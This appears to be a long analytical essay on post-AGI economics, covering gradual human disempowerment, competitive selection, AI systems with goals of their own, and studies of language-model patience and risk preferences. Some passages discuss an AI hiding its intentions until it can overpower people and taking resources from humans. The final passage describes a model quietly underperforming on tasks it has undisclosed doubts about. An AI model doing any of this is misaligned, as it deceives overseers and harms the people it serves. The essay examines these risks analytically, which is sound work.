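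In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and most consumers can spend because someone needs their work. Governments have also needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police willing to obey. After full automation, a government could collect its taxes from AI firms and enforce its laws with machines that never refused an order. Elections might continue, but ministers would rely on AI systems to draft new laws and interpret existing ones.

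This can happen without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to quicker rivals, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear falling behind. Young people also have less reason to learn skills that machines will soon have, which makes machines more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues discuss Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's work on a "production web", in which automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they are faster. This is a plausible route to the last row of Pueyo's table. Critch has put the chance of human extinction through this kind of gradual loss of control at 50%, though this is his personal judgement, not the output of a model.

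Protecting people in one area can weaken them in another. State payments can replace lost wages, but they leave people dependent on the state. If the state also protects culture from manipulative AI content, it gains more control over what citizens see.

The best existing evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens' taxes. Their governments can often buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and their citizens tend to take less part in politics. *Position* (2026), a paper that favours taxing the use of AI models, uses the same comparison to argue for passing such a tax before governments lose their reason to care about their citizens. It overstates the comparison by describing most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway, a democracy before it found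 oil, has used the income for its people's benefit. But Norwegians work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so Norway does not show how a state would treat citizens it did not need at all.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who expect to lose their jobs and influence form movements, elect different governments and sometimes fight. Any of these responses could slow the process, reverse it or send countries in different directions. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes corporations for AI agents, similarly argues that people would keep the power to vote and regulate AI.

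Jedlička is right that people would resist sliding into helplessness, but their success would depend on when they resisted. A general strike is powerful while firms need workers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd only while armies still use human soldiers. The legal right to vote would last longer, but its value depends on whether the machines that carry out government decisions obey whoever wins the election.

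### When a small share is too small

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well but influence a shrinking part of what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art than ever but have little power in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is very rich.

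The difference depends largely on prices. Bostrom has argued that when output is astronomical, even a tiny fraction of it is a fortune. Pueyo answers that this does not hold if the things people need remain scarce. Suppose output rises 10,000-fold and people receive 0.1% of it, which is ten times today's world output. If land rent is 5% of all income, it equals 500 times today's output. People could then rent only 2% of the land with their entire income. Farming now uses more than a third of it, so they could not feed themselves by present methods despite being nominally ten times richer.

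The same scarcity would make landowners rich. If people still owned a tenth of the land in this example, the rent would be 50 times today's world output. New ways of making food could also reduce the need for land. The example is therefore a reason for people to keep hold of land and not to measure their security by income alone.

Whether people could keep their land depends on what protects their property. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) derives a condition for legal rights to protect people from AI that does not care about them:

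AI's dependence on people + cost of conflict to AI > share of resources people need

Suppose people need 0.1% of all resources and AI gains nothing from trading with them. The law then protects people only if AI would lose more than 0.1% of all resources by taking theirs by force. Growth makes this condition easier to meet when people need a fixed quantity of goods, because that quantity becomes a smaller share of the total. It does not help with land, because the share people need may not fall.

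Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate people, just as short people do not conspire to murder tall ones. Groups that trade, work and live together seldom go to war, and an attack on one group's property would make every other group nervous about its own. This is a good reason to expect some restraint among many AI owners and systems. But tall and short people have similar abilities and need one another's work, and under full automation this would no longer be true of machines and people.

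Owners can also lose power without anyone stealing their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth when the Industrial Revolution began but lost its dominance to entrepreneurs whose fortunes grew faster.

### How strong the selection would be

Selection requires firms or minds to differ, to pass their differences on, and to grow at different rates because of them. Ems and AI systems pass on their differences almost perfectly, because a copy has the same values as the original. Firms do this poorly, because they do not have offspring and a new board can change the dividend overnight. Automated firms that copied their own software and policies into new subsidiaries would pass on their differences more as living things do.

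How much the differences matter is a question of arithmetic. Suppose most firms spend a share x of their available earnings on people and reinvest the rest, while a few reinvest everything. If all earn the same return, then by the time the majority has grown G-fold, the others have gained on it by a factor of

G^(x / (1 − x))

Output might grow about 10,000-fold before it reaches limits on energy and heat. The table shows the result at that point if the firms that spend nothing on people start with 1% of all capital.

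| Share of earnings that most firms spend on people | Capital held by firms that spend nothing on people, after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 9% |
| A third | 50% |
| Half | 99% |

The speed of growth makes no difference, because faster growth brings both the takeover and the physical limits closer. Moderate generosity would therefore largely survive a burst of growth. A society that gave people a tenth of an enormous output could make them very rich and fall only slightly behind firms that gave nothing. The same formula applies to minds that spend a tenth of their income on friendship and play, provided they earn more than they need to survive.

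But competition would continue after growth slowed. Once all the good sites for power stations are in use, a firm can expand only by taking sites from others, and one that spends nothing on people can bid slightly more for each site. Selection is much harsher for minds at bare subsistence, because an em that cannot pay for its hardware loses it. The table also leaves out theft, lobbying and new inventions, any of which could give ruthless firms a larger advantage than the money they save on people.

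Only some steps in these arguments are well established. Differences in growth rates do compound, and wages would fall to the cost of running a copy if anyone could make copies freely and copies could do every job. The history of rentier states partly supports the claim that governments neglect people they do not need. Pueyo and Bostrom assume, without showing, that firms with no owners would outgrow the rest and that minds would gain by giving up everything except work. All of the arguments also depend on nobody with enough power stopping the process.

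### Stopping the race

A rule weakens this selection if it applies equally to every competitor. A 20% tax on all firms slows their growth but gives none an advantage over the others, so a firm gains only by evading the tax, moving abroad or lobbying against it. Post-growth writers such as O'Neill and colleagues would go further and change who owns firms. Pueyo favours scoring firms on their social and environmental record, so that customers and governments buy from those that pay well and use few resources.

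Limits on copying would have a similar effect on wages. Hanson doubts they would hold, because cheap workers are so profitable that a ban without "global and draconian enforcement" would create a huge black market. In 1994, he preferred taxing copies and giving the proceeds to people who had lost their wages, though he noted the awkward result that minds at subsistence would be taxed to support people who were relatively rich. He also warned that delaying the change could make it more sudden and less equal, because cheaper hardware would let the first few ems fill nearly every job before others could join.

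Enforcement may be easier than Hanson feared, because limits on chips and energy would also restrict the number of working minds. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that if only some countries accepted such limits, the most powerful economies would be those whose people had the least influence. They expect limits of this kind to be mostly stopgaps, and know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

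In 2004, Bostrom proposed a "singleton" as a solution, meaning a single top-level authority that no rival can challenge. It could be a world government, a binding treaty with strong enforcement, or a less desirable arrangement. A singleton could tax minds that spent everything on expansion and support those that did not, without losing ground to a competitor. This would stop the race to expand, but competition also removes bad governments, so a singleton that adopted harmful aims could keep them indefinitely.

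A narrower authority that could only collect a common tax and limit computing would carry less of this risk, though it would still need the means to overrule any country or company. Once machines did its work, it would also stop depending on the people it protected, a problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe in ordinary states. Those people would have the most influence over its design while governments still needed their taxes and labour.

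## AI systems with economic goals of their own

Taxes and treaties can restrain competing firms, but they do not determine the goals of the AI systems running those firms. If these systems decided how much to save and what to make, their preferences would set the growth rate rather than human preferences. A "goal" here means a consistent tendency to steer events towards some outcomes, which does not require consciousness.

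### Goals and the means to reach them

*The End of History?* cites Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A highly capable AI could care about human welfare, proving theorems or making paperclips. The thesis is about which goals are possible, not which ones training is likely to produce.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most goals give a system reasons to acquire resources and keep itself running. For example, an AI that proves theorems and an AI that makes paperclips could both use more chips and energy. The argument is weaker for goals with a short deadline, because an AI that must finish a report tonight gains nothing from a factory that opens next year.

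### A goal without limit

People discount the future partly because they may not live to see it. An AI that can restart from a backup has less reason to discount it, so its discount rate (δ) could be close to zero. The table applies the saver's rule to people with a δ of 2% and to an AI with a δ of 0.1%, at two rates of return. The higher return is plausible while machines build machines, and the lower one once land and energy are scarce.

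| η | Growth of people's consumption, return of 50% | Growth of the AI's, return of 50% | People's, return of 3% | The AI's, return of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 49.9% | 1% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 24% | 25% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Patience alone makes little difference while returns are high. If everyone's η is 1, an AI that starts with 1% of all wealth needs about 240 years to own half of it. If people's η is 2 and the AI's is 1, it needs less than 18 years. Patience matters more after growth has slowed. In an economy of constant size, human investors would stop building when another machine returned less than 2%. The AI would keep building until the return fell to 0.1%, and so would use up more of the planet.

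An AI that values its billionth paperclip as much as its first has an η of 0. It would reinvest everything as long as the return stayed above its discount rate, and would make paperclips only when growth had run out. The economy would grow at the full 50% a year, faster than under any other goal. Any resources that people used would reduce what the AI could invest. One unit of energy that they used this year would otherwise have become about 22,000 units in 20 years. Supporting them would eventually take a tiny share of output, but even a tiny loss matters to an AI with an η of 0. Whether it acted to prevent that loss would depend on how much it would lose in a conflict.

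Selection could favour AI systems with economic goals of their own even if no developer chose those goals. In a model from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the fastest-growing AI lineages put less effort into human aims as they become more able to restore themselves without human help, and once that ability passes a threshold, they put in none.

### A goal that can be satisfied

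An AI's goal might instead require only a fixed amount of something, such as enough computing power to settle a list of questions. The AI would build until it had that amount and then only replace what wore out. The result would be a steady state whose size depended on the AI's goal rather than on physical limits or a human decision.

An AI's goal can have an end and still require a great deal of energy. If it required ten times the energy that people use today, energy use growing at 30% a year would reach that level in about nine years, and solar panels on 3% of the world's land could supply it. A goal that required a hundred times today's energy use would take 18 years and 30% of the land. If it required a thousand times today's energy use and the AI used fusion, waste heat could make the planet uninhabitable.

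Growth could also stop while billions of people were still poor, because an AI that had all it needed would have no reason to build anything more for them.

### Maximising GDP or profit

Developers might try to avoid both outcomes by giving AI a goal that they can measure, such as raising GDP. GDP usually rises when people become better off, but an AI could raise it in other ways. Because GDP leaves out unpaid housework and child care, an AI could raise it considerably by persuading neighbours to pay each other for this work, even if no more of it got done. In Trammell's example, the invention of the string quartet slows measured growth, so an AI that maximised measured growth would ban string quartets. GDP also includes investment, so it could grow explosively while machines built more machines and people bought nothing.

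Profit is a better guide as long as firms compete and customers have money, because firms then profit by making things people want. But it gives more weight to people who can spend more. If people made only 5% of all purchases, with firms and AI systems making the rest, a profit-maximising AI would have little reason to direct more than about 5% of its effort to serving them. It could also profit from monopoly, lobbying or pollution that it did not have to pay for. Both measures work tolerably today because the people and firms pursuing them have limited abilities and are constrained by laws, customers and staff. A much more capable AI would be better at finding cases where raising the measure does not improve human welfare.

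### Obedience to a few owners

If an AI had no aims beyond its instructions, the people instructing it would decide how much to produce and how to use the output. Suppose it serves 10,000 owners who each spend $100 million a year. Together they spend $1 trillion, or 1% of a world output of $100 trillion. If they want nothing more, the machines may stand idle. If they compete to be the richest, they may reinvest nearly everything, and the economy would grow almost as fast as under an AI with unlimited aims. They could also give most of the output away.

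*The End of History?* borrows the sociologist Anthony Giddens's distinction between resources that give control over things and resources that give control over people. It argues that superintelligent AI would be the most powerful resource for controlling people, so distributing goods would matter less than distributing control of the AI. It also finds a trade-off in the physicist Max Tegmark's scenarios. People ruled by a kind AI might be safe but would have no say, while people with a completely obedient AI would keep their say but might destroy themselves fighting over who gave the orders. Research that makes AI obedient therefore removes one danger without solving how power should be distributed.

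### Is AGI a kind of capital?

Most growth models treat AI as capital that people own, which leaves out AI with aims of its own. Jan Kulveit criticizes this assumption in *Post-AGI Economics as if Nothing Ever Happens* (2026). A tractor makes a farmer more productive but learns nothing and makes few decisions, whereas AGI could multiply like capital and also learn, decide and invent like workers. If AI systems owned capital and spent money on their own aims, economists should presumably count that spending as consumption.

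Kulveit argues that economic models also rely on doubtful assumptions about people. One is that human preferences are fairly stable, but far more capable AI might be able to change what people want, as parents usually can with a five-year-old. Another is that property is secure, although ownership is often just a database entry that a state is willing to enforce. Comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade, depends on the better worker's time being limited. Some economists expect it to preserve the value of human work, but if an AI can start another copy of itself, that value falls to the cost of running the copy, which could be 10,000 times below the minimum wage.

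Kulveit illustrates how such assumptions compound with an analysis that makes ten of them, each 60% likely to be right and each able to reverse the result. If they are independent, the chance that all ten hold is only 0.6%. This example overstates the problem for most real models, because their assumptions are related and many mistakes would not change the main result. One reader of the essay similarly objected that AI consumers would not undermine forecasts of explosive growth or of a falling labour share. That is true if the AI's aims have no limit, but an AI with a goal that it could satisfy would end growth early. Kulveit's criticism most weakens conclusions about who benefits, because these depend directly on who owns the machines and whether anyone enforces that ownership.

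### When AI keeps its earnings

Growiec and colleagues do consider AI that controls its own income. In their model, AI systems keep a fraction ζ_AI of the income from AI services and a fraction ζ_K of the income from physical capital, which includes chips and robots. Leaving out taxes and transfers,

people's income = (1 − ζ_K) × capital income + wages + (1 − ζ_AI) × income from AI services

If π_K, π_H and π_AI are the shares of output that go to capital, human work and AI services, it follows that

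people's share = (1 − ζ_K)π_K + π_H + (1 − ζ_AI)π_AI

AI's share = ζ_K π_K + ζ_AI π_AI

After full automation, π_K approaches 1 as hardware becomes the scarce input. If an AI kept all its earnings but never bought anything, its share of income would therefore rise and then dwindle. It would stay rich only if it bought chips and robots while its services still earned a lot. The figures below are made up to illustrate this and assume that AI keeps everything its services earn.

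| Stage | Capital's share | Wages | AI services | Capital that AI owns | AI's share of income | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before full automation, with AI as a cheap tool | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| AI services in great demand | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Hardware scarce, AI has bought none | 90% | 2% | 8% | 0% | 8% | 92% |
| Hardware scarce, AI has bought some | 90% | 2% | 8% | 30% | 35% | 65% |
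| Long run, AI has saved more than people | 100% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 95% | 5% |

Growiec and colleagues describe several ways in which AI could gain this control. Managers might hand it over under pressure to raise profits and market share, the law might recognise AI systems as persons, or AI systems might act through human "puppets" or break the law. If AI systems respected human property, two economies would grow side by side, and the human economy's share of the total would shrink towards zero. Inequality among people might fall, since the fastest-growing fortunes would belong to AI systems. But the two economies would compete for land, energy and minerals, and a sufficiently capable AI might then stop respecting human property and decide how much income to leave people.

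The model treats income that goes to AI the same as income that goes to foreign owners, because people at home lose it either way. The two may differ in practice, since foreign owners usually want to buy something in return, while an AI that made everything it used might want nothing from people.

Growiec and colleagues expect the human economy to stagnate beside the AI one, but that depends on whether people could hire AI to run their own machines. If they could, their capital would earn the same return as the AI systems' capital, and they would fall behind only to the extent that they consumed more. Taxes could also raise people's share. In the last row of the table, a 30% tax on income from AI-owned capital would raise it from 5% to about 34%, for as long as the AI systems paid the tax. A consumption tax would miss this income, since the AI systems would spend it on more hardware and research.

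### Would growth figures give a warning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned of human extinction, thinks that growth figures would show no sign of a coming catastrophe. In a 2021 exchange with the researcher Paul Christiano, he argued that regulation and slow adoption would keep AI out of much of the economy, so GDP might look normal until a system in a laboratory became able to overpower people. An AI that planned to do so would also have good reason to work well and avoid causing alarm until it was ready.

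Christiano expected weaker systems to transform the economy first. He forecast that world output would double within four years, which takes growth of 19% a year, before it first doubled within one year. Growth of about 3% in 2026 fits both views. Growth of 19% a year while people were still firmly in control would be evidence against Yudkowsky, but normal growth is at most weak evidence for him, because nearly everyone who expects a later transformation predicts it too. His argument does give a good reason not to treat normal growth as evidence of safety.

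Fast growth would not reveal what AI systems were aiming at, because an AI that meant to make everyone rich and one that meant to fill the world with paperclips would both begin by building power stations and chip factories.

### AI that aims for enough

If unlimited goals are the problem, one response is to build AI without them. O'Neill and colleagues propose that AI should satisfice, meeting several thresholds at once without letting a surplus on one offset a shortfall on another. They find it harder to imagine a disaster from an AI tasked with bringing humanity inside the Doughnut than from one tasked with maximising GDP. This approach has the clear advantage of limiting the damage from a badly chosen target, because the AI stops once it reaches the target, whereas a maximiser would keep going.

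But an AI with a modest goal may choose a drastic way to reach it. The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2011 that a satisficer has no reason to avoid building a maximiser. Suppose an AI has to ensure that everyone gets 2,500 calories a day. It could manage the world's farms, or it could build a second AI that produces as much food as possible. Both plans meet the threshold, and the second may be easier. The Doughnut's outer ring partly addresses this problem, since a food maximiser would soon exceed the limits on land and water use, but it does not protect against an AI that maximises something the limits do not cover.

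In 2014 Bostrom described a related difficulty caused by uncertainty. If one granary gives a 99% chance of feeding everyone, a second might raise it to 99.99%, and a third would raise it again. An AI that tried to be as sure as possible would keep building granaries forever. Developers could tell it to accept 99%, but they would still need a rule for choosing among the plans that reach 99%. Jessica Taylor proposed one in 2016, in which the AI picks at random from, say, the best 1% of the actions that a person might take. The AI is then at most 100 times as likely as that person to take any given disastrous action, which is reassuring only if people almost never take such actions.

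The thresholds could also be wrong. A minimum income set in dollars might no longer buy food if land became extremely expensive. A target for resource use per planet is easier to meet with fewer people. An AI might reach a life-satisfaction threshold by persuading people to want less, which is the influence over preferences that worries Kulveit. Satisficing reduces the damage from some mistakes, but someone still has to list everything that matters and train an AI that reliably pursues what is on the list.

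### Patience, risk and fairness in today's models

Researchers have begun to measure what language models choose when a question has no correct answer. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models released up to November 2025. Each model chose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. The researchers asked each question 20 times, reversed the order of the options half the time, and calculated the interest rate that best fitted the answers.

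In another test, the models ran a small company for 30 rounds, assigning four workers of different ability to tasks of different sizes. Giving the most able workers the largest tasks raised revenue, while equal pay reduced it by about 30%. The table shows the scores of six of the models on a scale from 0 (always favoured equality) to 1 (always favoured revenue).

| Language model | Implied yearly interest rate | Equality (0) or revenue (1) |
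|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.16 |

None of the 16 models behaved as if its discount rate were near zero. But the figures are probably not discount rates, and may instead reflect the models' information about interest rates. A sensible adviser who knows that savings earn about 5% will refuse $103 in a year instead of $100 today, however patient the adviser is. Even if the figures were discount rates, they would slow growth only slightly. With a return of 50% and an η of 1, growth would be between 39% and 46%.

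The patience scores were fairly consistent. Giving the user any of 36 names barely changed them, and newer models contradicted themselves less. The fairness scores were less consistent. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 0.19, but every one of its runs scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so it seems to have committed to one position in each run.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that language models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people on a standard questionnaire on impatience. By the questionnaire's usual formula, $100 due in 100 days is worth about $43 today to a typical person and $70 to $86 to the models. But asking for step-by-step reasoning made one small model less patient and a larger one more patient.

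A further test asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, sometimes with a deadline of one to five years that only the smaller sum could meet. When there was a deadline, the small model at the centre of the study still chose the larger sum about half the time, depending on which option was listed first. Only leading commercial models passed reliably. The researchers also added a signal to the small model's internal activity, which multiplied its odds of favouring the long term by about 3.4.

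Attitudes to risk give another estimate of how quickly extra money loses its value. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investments with different average returns and different amounts of risk. They fitted the choices with

value = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the average return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation (a measure of how widely it varies), and β measures dislike of risk. Every model disliked risk, with β between 0.0031 and 0.0114. Consider an investment that returns 10% on average with a standard deviation of 30%. By this formula, the boldest model would swap it for a certain 7%, and the most cautious would swap it even for a certain loss of 1.4%.

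The models nearly always ranked the investments consistently and never preferred one that was worse in every respect. But adding a third option clearly worse than one of the original two often changed how strongly they preferred one over the other, and most models chose between identical investments by position alone. Having to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, may have made these problems worse. Buchanan and Foster also retrained an open model to a chosen level of caution with high precision. If AI systems keep a real aversion to risk, that would be moderately good news, because they might prefer a secure small share of the world to a gamble on taking all of it. However, caution with a client's savings is weak evidence that an AI would be cautious in that situation.

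### Do these choices amount to preferences?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that large language models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training data, and it examines the rates at which they trade one outcome for another. Its evidence comes from asking models which of two outcomes they prefer, when the answer has no consequences for them. Models can also deny having preferences. In an example from *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model that had chosen between sums of money said it had no preferences and had estimated how impatient a typical person would be. Such denials are not reliable evidence either, since a model may have learned to give them.

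The preferences a model appears to have depend heavily on the format of the test. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 written dilemmas. When the models could answer "depends" or "equal" about the values but had to choose in the dilemmas, the two rankings agreed fairly well. Allowing those answers raised the correlation for one large Llama model from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero for many of them because they declined so often. Reminding models of their stated values did not reliably help. Many of the preferences that forced choices seem to reveal may therefore be weak or absent.

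In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) came closer to real decisions by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When offered a shorter or longer version of the same job, models picked the shorter one more often if the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The researchers call the kind of text models wrote when free to write anything "leisure", and models nearly always preferred questions that led to it. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Among professional tasks, they tended to prefer scientific and technical work to real estate. Stronger models had stronger and more consistent preferences, which suggests that AI preferences will become more important as AI improves.

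These preferences are mild, and nobody has shown that a model would acquire money or machines to satisfy them. They could still affect an economy that ran on AI labour. Wang and colleagues warn that models may work less hard on tasks they would rather avoid. Suppose a model completes 80 of 100 coding tasks when it has no objection to the work, but only 50 of 100 equally hard ones when it has ethical doubts that it doesn't disclose. Its employer would get 30 fewer completed tasks, a loss of more than a third.

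The doubts in this example might be reasonable, and the model need not have money or power as a goal. If it refused openly, the employer could discuss the objection or give the work to someone else, but if it hid its lack of effort, an employer with no matched tasks for comparison would probably conclude that the work was hard.
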